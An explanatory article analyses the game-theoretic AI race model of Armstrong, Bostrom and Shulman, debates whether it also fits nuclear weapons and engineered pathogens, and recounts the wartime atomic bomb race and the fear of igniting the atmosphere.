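# Does the AI race model describe any dangerous technology? Comparing AI with nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

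## The race model and what it assumes

In a technology race, several companies, laboratories or states each try to be the first to build the same thing. If the technology is hazardous, a competitor can often save time by skipping tests and precautions, and a resulting accident may harm people who had no part in the race. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose.

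*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies game theory to a race to build the first true artificial intelligence. Its central result is that teams can run a very high risk of disaster even if they all want to avoid one and all reason correctly. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites it as one of its starting points, for showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

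The variables of this race model are skill, caution, hostility and the number of teams. None of them is specific to computers, so the equations might describe a race for an atomic bomb or an engineered pathogen as well as they describe a race for AI. Whether they do depends on the model's assumptions, several of which are easy to miss.

### Teams, scores and payoffs

The race has n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and a team cannot change it. A team can only choose its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the technology first, and its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

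Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while team B has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.3. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.4, so B wins despite being less capable, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If B had chosen the same safety level as A, A would have won and the chance of disaster would have been 40%.

The larger the capability range, μ, the more winning depends on skill rather than on willingness to cut safety. Safety always runs from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.1, teams differ in skill by at most 0.1, so a small cut in safety outweighs any lead. If μ is 10, giving up every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible skill gap.

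The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins and whose project succeeds,
- 1 − e for a team whose rival wins and succeeds,
- 0 for everybody if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a team does not care who builds the technology as long as somebody does so safely. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret the values in between as proportions, so e = 0.4 means that a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as disaster. A winner with safety level s therefore has an expected payoff of s, and each loser has an expected payoff of (1 − e) times the winner's s.

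Enmity, e, is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. Suppose a government values its own victory at +10, a rival's victory at −10 and a catastrophe at −1,000. Its enmity is 20 divided by 1,010, or about 0.02. Even if this government hates its rival, its enmity in the model is very low because it considers a catastrophe far worse than losing. For e to reach 0.5, it would have to value the catastrophe at only −30. Assuming high enmity is therefore a strong claim about what the competitors believe, and the larger the disaster, the stronger the claim.

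### Nash equilibrium, and a race in the dark

To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, explain the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. If both are at the same shop, neither wants to leave, even the one who likes it less. Meeting at either shop is therefore an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily what everyone would have picked.

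In the simplest version of the race, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own staff and resources but not how hard AI was or which route led there. Since all the teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same safety level s. We can find s by supposing that every team has chosen it and checking whether one of them would want to cut its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

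- Before the cut, each team wins with probability 1/n.
- The cut raises the team's score by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. (This holds for any number of teams.)
- Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains it es. The expected benefit of the cut is ε × es/μ.
- The cut also has a cost. If the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, its project is now less safe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

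At the equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal, so es/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives

s = μ/(en),

with a ceiling of 1, because safety cannot exceed 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Above this level of safety a cut pays, and below it a team does better by adding precautions. The descent stops where it does because the benefit of winning contains s itself: as everyone becomes more reckless, the prize is less likely to survive and so is less worth stealing.

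With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster. This is an equilibrium because neither team can raise its expected payoff by changing s alone. When both choose 0.5, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. A team that lowers s to 0.4 wins 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff falls to 0.238. A team that raises s to 0.6 wins only 40.5% of the time, and its expected payoff falls to 0.243.

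If both teams instead choose full safety, each expects 0.5, twice its equilibrium payoff. But a team that lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 raises its own payoff to about 0.54 and leaves its rival with about 0.41, so the rival has reason to lower its safety too. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. Each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others, until further cuts would no longer raise its payoff.

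If enmity falls to 0.5, the formula gives s = 1 and the risk is zero. With five teams and e = 1, s is 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

### When teams know their own capability

In the private-information version, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals' capabilities, so it can now choose how cautious to be based on x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to give up some of its capability. A team with capability x therefore wins when every rival has less than x, which happens with probability (x/μ) raised to the power n − 1.

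The reasoning is the same as before, with one complication. Stronger teams turn out to be more careful, so the teams' scores lie closer together than their capabilities do, and a small cut in safety carries a team past more rivals than it otherwise would. For two teams the balance of benefit and cost becomes es/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. If safety is a fixed fraction of capability, that fraction has to be 1/(1 + e). For n teams the general answer is

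s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1.

Weak teams take the largest risks because cutting safety hurts a team only when it would have won without the cut, which is rare for a weak team.

In the example with two teams, where μ = 1 and e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability is the higher of two random draws between 0 and 1, which averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%. At e = 0.5, each team sets its safety at its capability divided by 1.5 instead of 2, and the risk is 56%.

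In this version, the danger remains even as enmity approaches zero, a consequence of the formula that the paper does not discuss. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk falls only to 33%. When enmity is tiny, the teams' scores are so close together that a team which adds a little caution will lose to much weaker teams, which take the fewest precautions. So even a team that cares only about a safe outcome, and hardly at all about who achieves it, has a reason not to slow down.

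### When teams know everyone's capability

In the public-information version, every team knows every team's capabilities, and the important quantity is the gap, Δ, between the most capable team and the second most capable. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it.

Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the runner-up must make up the whole gap, so it has to go below s − Δ, and winning would then be worth at most s − Δ to it. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, and that is the same as saying that s is no larger than Δ/e. The leader goes up to this limit:

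s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) obtains the same result as a special case of a more general model of two rival states. It also gives the runner-up's safety level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. With a gap of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2 and the runner-up 0.1, which brings their scores level, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With the same gap and e = 1, the leader chooses 0.1 and the runner-up abandons safety completely. The runner-up has nothing to lose by doing so, because it values a rival's success no more than a disaster.

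The average gap between two random draws from 0 to 1 is one-third, so the risk is 67% at μ = 1 and e = 1. If e is 0.5 instead, the risk is 42%. In a quarter of those races, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and can choose complete safety. In the private-information version, no team reaches complete safety at these values, however strong it is.

### What moves the risk

The percentages below follow from the three formulas, all at μ = 1.

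| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Armstrong and colleagues think people can work to lower it by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues examine a more contractual approach, in which firms promise in advance to donate part of an extremely large profit to good causes, so that the loser has less to fear. If firms at e = 1 pledge half the prize, and regard the donated half as 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity drops to 0.625.

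A larger capability range, μ, also reduces the risk everywhere, because carelessness brings less advantage. Policy can do little to change μ because it is mostly a property of the technology. The paper's only suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nothing about themselves or one another. But at e = 0.5, it is safer when every team knows everything than when each team knows only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when enmity and μ are both low. Their abstract therefore somewhat overstates the result they call surprising, that the danger increases as teams know more about one another and themselves.

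When μ is large, the order is clear again. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is zero under no information, about 1% under private information and about 10% under public information. Under private information, the winner can be dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as the range widens. Under public information, the winner can be dangerous whenever the two best teams are close in capability.

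More teams usually mean more danger, but private information again produces an exception. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and a little over 1% with five, because a larger field is more likely to include a team strong enough to win safely. These percentages show which way the risk moves and how sharply, but they are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or e for a real race.

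### What the payoffs assume

All of these results depend on a few assumptions about the technology and the people racing for it. Some are explicit in the paper, but others are clear only when a reader looks for an outcome that the payoffs leave out.

The model assumes exactly one winner. The race ends when the top-scoring team finishes, and the second team does not build its own version a few years later. This is a weaker condition than winner-takes-all, a phrase people often attach to the model. The loser of a successful race gets 1 − e, which is half the winner's payoff at e = 0.5 and nothing only at e = 1. The paper's graphs cover both values, and as the table shows, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 can reduce the chance of disaster in a two-team race from 50% to zero.

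Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, because the danger arises when the finished technology comes into use, not while teams are working on it. A losing team harms nobody even if it took no precautions, so the model leaves out accidents in a loser's laboratory. Emery-Xu and colleagues later let the loser's precautions matter as well.

The model assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. Each gets a payoff of 0, whether or not it caused the disaster and however careful it was. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not be the end of humanity, since an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would also leave every firm with the same loss. The model cannot represent a disaster that falls mainly on one side, whether that is the careless team or an enemy it was targeting.

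A team that cuts safety moves faster, gaining one unit of score for each unit of safety it gives up. Without this safety-performance tradeoff, the race would be harmless, because no team could get ahead by being careless. In *Superintelligence 28*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter doubted that safety and capability are related so simply in real AI work, and judged the model most useful for probing assumptions. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. This leaves no room for luck in research, and Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption and replace it in their own version.

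The model has a fixed number of teams, and all of them must compete. Even a team at full safety (s = 1) has a score and may win. The team with the highest score always builds the technology, and the model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds it.

The model assigns no payoff to a world without the technology, so it can be used to compare a careful race with a reckless one, but not to decide whether to race at all. In the two-team race at e = 1 with no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams would value a world without the technology at more than 0.25 on the same scale, both would be better off if the race never took place.

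Later models have partly filled the gap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment and can choose zero. Roussel and colleagues let states choose between racing and pausing, but they treat a pause as full safety, so the possible results are still a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe. They also consider it an advance that their model lets a catastrophe be worse than geopolitical defeat, but the 2013 race model already allowed this. In that model, disaster is worse than defeat whenever e is below 1, and far worse when e is very low.

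Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that they could also have given teams different levels of enmity towards each other, made the teams' knowledge of capabilities imprecise, or let the race unfold over time. They thought the simpler model was enough to gain useful insights.

The paper's introduction says that the model was designed for races to build AI but also applies to similar competitions, "especially technological races where there is a large advantage to reaching the goal first". The conclusion adds that the model and its variants may help in planning and regulating other disruptive innovations, but the paper does not name any. The condition about a large advantage is better read as a guide to where the model predicts serious trouble than as part of the mathematics, since the formulas work for any enmity (e) from 0 to 1. A large advantage to the winner raises e, and for two teams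 at μ = 1 who know nothing of their capabilities, there is no danger until e passes 0.5.

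## The dispute over which technologies the model describes

In May 2017, Armstrong posted the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and AI, under the title *AI arms race*. The paper claimed that its model applied to other technological races but named none, and commenters soon began discussing which ones might qualify. In a short, informal exchange, they raised most of the factors that determine whether a technology fits the model.

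### The exchange on LessWrong

One commenter asked whether the model contained anything specific to AI. Someone could replace "AI" with an easy way to bioengineer anything, or with a "super death ray of doom", and the model would stay the same.

Armstrong replied that in the paper, a team that wins the AI race safely wins everything, and if the winner's project goes wrong, everyone loses. He thought bioengineering and death rays don't really have those two properties.

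A commenter corrected him on winning everything, since a safe winner gets only 1 and every other team still gets 1 − e. The commenter then offered payoffs for both technologies:

| Technology | A team wins | A rival wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineering | It becomes healthy and wealthy | It may get part of that health and wealth | A plague wipes out everyone |
| Superweapons | It rules the world | It lives on as a second-class citizen in a peaceful empire | Someone uses the weapon and everyone dies |

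The correction is right, but the two examples differ in enmity. Suppose the loser of a bioengineering race gets half of the winner's benefits (e = 0.5), while the loser of a superweapon race gets second-class citizenship, worth a tenth as much as ruling the world (e = 0.9). With two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster is zero for bioengineering and 44% for superweapons. A technology can therefore fit the model's payoffs even if the model doesn't predict that it will end badly.

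The superweapon example also doesn't match the race model's cause of disaster. In the model, disaster happens because the winner skipped precautions to finish first. A weapon that kills everyone when fired is dangerous because somebody might fire it, and more careful development wouldn't necessarily make that less likely. The plague is a better match, since a laboratory that skips precautions could release one by accident.

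One commenter thought the race in the paper looked quite like the race to build nuclear weapons. Armstrong didn't see the similarity. He wrote that the nuclear arms race had taken place without destruction, and that it wasn't clear what safety the competitors might have been skimping on. He added that coming second in a nuclear arms race is not so bad.

The lack of destruction is weak evidence against applying the model, because the model predicts only a probability of disaster. Even at a predicted risk of 67%, about one race in three would end safely. Armstrong's other points are stronger. If the competitors had no precautions to give up, there was no tradeoff between safety and performance, and if coming second is tolerable, enmity is low.

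A commenter then asked whether Armstrong would feel the same way if Hitler had concentrated more on a nuclear programme and had been less prejudiced against Jewish scientists. This is a good reply to the claim about coming second, because enmity depends on the rivals as well as the technology. A government that could accept an ally's bomb might think an identical bomb held by an enemy almost as bad as a catastrophe.

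The two sides also seem to have been thinking of different races. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter distinguished an arms race, in which each side wants the stronger force in case of a fight, from a technology race, in which each side wants to get the technology first. The effort to build the first atomic bomb was a technology race by this definition, even though the technology was a weapon. Armstrong's remark about an arms race without destruction best fits the stockpiling after 1945, whereas the question about Hitler concerns the race for the first bomb. Coming second could be tolerable in the arms race but terrible in the technology race, so both sides could be right.

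Armstrong ended by admitting that people can fit the model to many problems, but he still suspected that AI would fit it "more naturally than most".

Another comment in the thread drew a different contrast between AI and nuclear weapons. If neither side pursues nuclear weapons, both end up in much the same position as after a very close race, but with a lot of money saved. AI would bring huge benefits unless it failed equally drastically, so two sides that both stay out of the race give up something valuable. The race model can't represent this difference because it leaves out the case where both stay out.

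### Generality and fit

Participants in the thread conflate two questions. One is whether the mathematics is general, which a reader can answer from the paper alone. The derivation of the formulas would be the same if the teams were racing to make a vaccine or a bomb. The commenter who proposed the death ray was right about this, and Armstrong eventually agreed.

The other question is whether a particular technology has the payoffs and tradeoffs that the mathematics assumes. The paper can't answer that without evidence about the technology and the people competing for it. The formula for exponential growth likewise applies to anything that grows in proportion to its size, but somebody has to measure a colony of bacteria to find out whether it grows that way. Armstrong's claim that AI fits "more naturally than most" concerns this question, so the generality of the formulas is no argument against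 it.

It is easy to invent payoffs that match the model. Since e can take any value from 0 to 1, the model can represent almost any division of benefits between winner and loser, as long as the winner does at least as well as the loser and the loser does at least as well as in a disaster. A technology is more likely to fall outside the model for another reason, such as that its accidents might harm only one side, a losing team might cause a disaster, or two teams might both succeed. The payoffs that the commenter listed for bioengineering and superweapons settle only the first of these points.

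### The case that the model is general

The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), has a reference entry titled *AI race* that treats the race for AI as one example of a technology race. According to the entry, the model applies to any technology that meets two conditions: the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits, and each team can go faster by relaxing the precautions against its dangers.

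The history of the mathematics supports this view. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* builds on models of AI competition and on economists' models of patent races, in which firms compete to be first to an invention. It traces the patent models to work by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980. Economists were therefore studying the rewards of being first more than thirty years before Armstrong and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI.

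A general model would also be more useful than one that applied only to AI. Nobody can repeat the race to build the first advanced AI to see how often it ends in disaster, but governments and laboratories have already competed over other hazardous technologies. If those races had the same structure, their history would provide some evidence about whether competitors give up safety when a rival is close.

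The EA Forum's two conditions are not quite enough, however, because they leave out shared loss. Suppose a drug company cuts its trials short to win a patent, and the drug injures patients. Both conditions hold, because the company stood to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits and saved time by being careless. But its rivals don't suffer as it does, and may even pick up its customers. Rivals that would gain from its failure have a reason to let it go first, which makes caution more attractive than the race model predicts.

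### The case that AI fits best

Supporters of this view can argue that AI combines features that other technologies have only separately. Two years before the race model, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about arms races and the intelligence explosion. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that AI able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would greatly accelerate progress by designing its own successors. A team with a small lead at the start could then soon have a very large one. The EA Forum entry suggests that the benefits might give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. The model's assumption of exactly one winner would then be more realistic for AI than for a weapon that a rival can build a few years later.

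LessWrong's *AI arms race*, a reference entry with the same title as Armstrong's post, says the work on arms races and intelligence explosions has identified a few important differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which may produce dynamics not seen in other arms races. It also predicts that a group will sacrifice safety for speed if it would gain the benefits of an intelligence explosion while the whole world bore the risks.

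Recent work on AI races makes similar assumptions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, and that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. In the race model, such officials would have high enmity. Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most consequential instance" of this kind of race. That claim concerns how much is at stake, and it leaves open that races for other technologies have the same structure.

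This view faces a difficulty because the two properties Armstrong named, winning everything and losing everything, are in tension. A worse disaster lowers enmity unless a rival's victory is also worse, so a government that expects careless AI to kill everyone has high enmity only if it considers a rival's success nearly as bad as extinction. A government could also race recklessly because it doesn't believe the warnings, but it would then be mistaken about the risk, which the teams in the race model know exactly.

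The assumption of a single winner is also open to dispute. One commenter in the 2017 thread argued that AI development has many useful intermediate stages, so companies want to have the best system throughout the race, not just at the end. Another commenter agreed that this would be true if there were a long period of intermediate systems before superintelligence, but not if somebody designed a superintelligence from scratch.

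Not all models of AI races assume a shared loss, either. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race for AI supremacy that takes a set number of development rounds. Safe participants bear an extra cost and advance at normal speed, while unsafe participants avoid the cost and advance faster. If being unsafe makes a team 25% faster, a project that takes a safe team 100 rounds takes an unsafe team 80. This tradeoff is much like the one in the race model, but a disaster harms only the unsafe participant who causes it. A careful team may still lose the race. So researchers can agree that they are modelling AI, and even that carelessness speeds up development, but disagree about who suffers when something goes wrong.

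### The case that the model fits nothing well, including AI

Several objections in the 2017 thread apply to AI itself. In the model, a team picks one safety level and keeps it until the race ends. One commenter pointed out that a laboratory's investment in safety might change radically over time, and might rise a lot if its leaders came to believe that their work threatened humanity's survival. Another commenter doubted that carelessness would always help a team. A developer that neglects control of its own software may end up with a system that useless or malicious programs can subvert, so it needs at least some kinds of safety to build anything effective. One commenter suggested that with 1,000 teams, several would reach AI at about the same time, which could leave the world divided between different AIs.

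*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges the idea that countries have to race at all. Supporters of racing believe that the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the benefits of racing may be smaller than supporters think, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. They argue that racing is not in a country's own interest for these reasons, and because it is risky and alternatives exist.

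Their argument weakens the race model less than it may appear to. They agree that racing involves giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, which is one of the model's main assumptions. The race model isn't a prisoner's dilemma either, because a team's best choice depends on what its rival does. With two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, the best response to a completely safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82, and to a rival with no precautions it is about 0.33. The more serious problem they raise is whether a country should enter the race at all, which the model can't settle.

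Other critics object to the language of races. Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, argues that the fear of a German bomb, which drove scientists on the Manhattan Project, was mistaken because Germany had no serious nuclear programme during the war. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which he later co-wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that such fears can be overblown and costly. It uses the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a military buildup poorly matched to the dangers a state faces. The EA Forum entry warns that when public leaders and intellectuals describe AI as a winner-takes-all competition, they may make cooperation harder and conflict worse.

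Belfield's history only partly answers the commenter who brought up Hitler. In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety. But if it wrongly believes it has one rival, with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, it will run the same 50% risk of disaster as in a real race. The model can therefore describe how people behave when they are mistaken about being in a race. The sensible remedy in that case is better information, rather than the mutual restraint that real rivals need.

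Each objection in this group is that the model leaves something out. Every model does, but an omission matters if adding the missing feature would change the predictions, for instance by making caution the winning strategy or by allowing a disaster that the winner could not prevent.

### Five questions for each technology

Whether a technology fits the race model depends on the answers to five questions.

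1. **How much does the winner gain over the loser?** This is the question of enmity. Since enmity depends on who the rivals are, the same technology can have different answers in different decades.

2. **Does a disaster harm all the competitors alike?** The race model assumes that it does. If the harm falls mainly on the careless team, that team has more reason to be careful. If it falls mainly on other people, the team has less.

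3. **Does cutting safety buy speed?** It does if testing and containment take time that a team could spend on development. If precautions cost little time, or if a careless team tends to build something that doesn't work, competition gives nobody a reason to be reckless.

4. **Can only the winner cause the disaster, or can any competitor?** Suppose two laboratories each have a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophic accident. If only the winner's accident matters, the risk is 10%. If either laboratory can cause the catastrophe, and their accidents are independent, the risk is 19%, and it keeps rising as more laboratories join.

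5. **How does everyone fare if nobody builds the technology?** The race model has no answer to this, but any decision about a ban depends on it. If the competitors would be about as well off without the technology, as one commenter believed of nuclear weapons, a ban that everyone obeys costs them very little. If they would be giving up large benefits, they may prefer to accept some risk and look for a safer way to compete.

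## The wartime race for the atomic bomb

An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In a large enough mass of the right material, this chain reaction releases an enormous amount of energy almost at once. Britain, Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States all worked on such a bomb during the Second World War. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) calls this something of a natural experiment because it shows how the same project went in five countries.

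The wartime race for the atomic bomb is the closest historical match to the race model. The scientists who pressed for an American bomb wanted it built before Hitler had one. For a time, some of them took seriously the possibility that a single explosion would kill everyone on Earth.

### How the race began

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of a chain reaction five years earlier and had kept it secret because of its military uses. In early 1939 he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their results secret. In New York, Enrico Fermi wanted to publish but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team published anyway, and their second article, on 22 April, showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials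 held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office started a project.

*The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* recounts that Szilard next drafted a letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt, which warned of German research into nuclear weapons and urged an American effort to counter it. Little happened until 1941, when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb. The head of the American committee had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Once the government committed itself, its programme, the Manhattan Project, grew very fast. Ord puts its spending at $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three.

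### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, led a small group studying whether a fission bomb could set off a larger explosion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This explosion would need extreme heat to make light nuclei fuse, or join, which releases energy. Teller, a member of the group, asked what the same heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can also fuse, so a bomb might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised the same worry about the oceans.

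Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates their meeting to July 1943, but Ord dates the episode to 1942. So did Hans Bethe, who was in the group and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

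Bethe gave his account in a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller then asked another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to study the problem more thoroughly.

The fullest surviving version is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. A fusion reaction spreads only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses, so the three physicists calculated both quantities. Hot air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons, which escapes because air is transparent. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to expect. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered,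 and they concluded that no self-sustaining reaction was likely to start.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is slightly less certain than later accounts suggest. It notes that the safety margin shrank at very high temperatures, leaves open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and calls further work "highly desirable". The report also dates from August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the calculations that reassured people beforehand.

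By the time of that test, codenamed Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the leading theorists no longer took the danger seriously. Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe said he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and had worried only that a part he had helped design would stop the bomb from going off properly.

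German scientists had a similar worry, though about fission rather than fusion. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop, and that Heisenberg had given no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become "a glowing star".

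Historians disagree about whether this fear influenced Germany's decision not to build a bomb. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* lists it as one of three reasons, along with shortages of labour and materials and a forecast that a bomb would take three or four years. Ball rejects this and says German scientists doubted they could finish in time to affect the war. Speer's account supports Ball, though it is one man's recollection, published in 1970. In it, Hitler already thought there was little profit in the idea and joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

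### Where "three in a million" came from

Many accounts of the bomb say that Compton set a limit on the risk he would accept. That limit comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts Buck's claim that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. According to Buck, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work continued.

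In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Richard Rhodes included the story in his 1986 history of the bomb. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. Roger Batzel, then director of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, told the US Department of Energy much the same. But Bethe had once been more guarded, telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time.

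There are other reasons to doubt Buck's story. Ball points out that many of her quotations from Compton match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations, and that this was why the idea still troubled him years later. If Bethe was right, Compton can hardly have compared the result with a limit of his own.

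### What the threshold would imply

Even if nobody applied the threshold, it is a useful example of how to work out enmity (e) from the risk somebody is willing to take.

Suppose that if the United States tries, it will certainly get the bomb first but will ignite the atmosphere with probability p, and that if the United States doesn't try, Germany will certainly win.

- Building gives the United States an expected payoff of 1 − p, because a disaster is worth 0.
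- Refusing gives it the loser's payoff, 1 − e.

Building is better for a team only if the risk, p, is below the team's enmity, e. Enmity is therefore the highest risk the team will accept, so a limit of three in a million means that e is about 0.000003.

This value is very low. It means that the fall from victory to ignition is more than 300,000 times as bad as the fall from victory to defeat. Somebody with this enmity who counted only the lives of the roughly 2.3 billion people in the world at the time would think a German victory about as bad as 7,000 deaths. Compton could have had an enmity this low only if he gave great weight to the generations that ignition would prevent from being born.

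A German victory was never certain, though. Let g be the probability that Germany would build a bomb and win if the United States refused, and suppose that otherwise the Allies would do as well as if they had won the race. Refusing then gives 1 − ge, so building is better if p is below ge. The threshold determines only the product of g and e. If the enmity e is 0.02, as in the earlier example of a government that hates its rival, g would have to be about one in 6,700. The people who urged Roosevelt to act must have thought a German bomb far more likely than that.

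The formula also leaves out a peculiarity of this risk. As Ord notes, a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as well as an American one. If Germany was certain to build a bomb, an American refusal would have protected nobody, and any value of e above zero would have justified going first. When the German bomb carries the same risk, a team should accept any p below

ge/(1 − g + ge).

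This limit is almost exactly e when g = 0.5, rather than half of e, and there is no limit when g = 1.

Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test, so g was zero and both formulas give a limit of zero. If the physicists had still believed in a real chance of ignition, only the war against Japan or advantages after the war could have justified the test.

A probability as precise as three in a million is suspicious. Polborn (2025), whose game-theoretic paper *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* opens with this episode, calls such an exact bound "pure fantasy". In any simulation of a nuclear explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, so the main uncertainty is whether the physicists chose the right model. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate was perhaps 1%, over 3,000 times Buck's figure.

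He and Ord both support their doubts with a later mistake. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded about three times that. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be sure it was.

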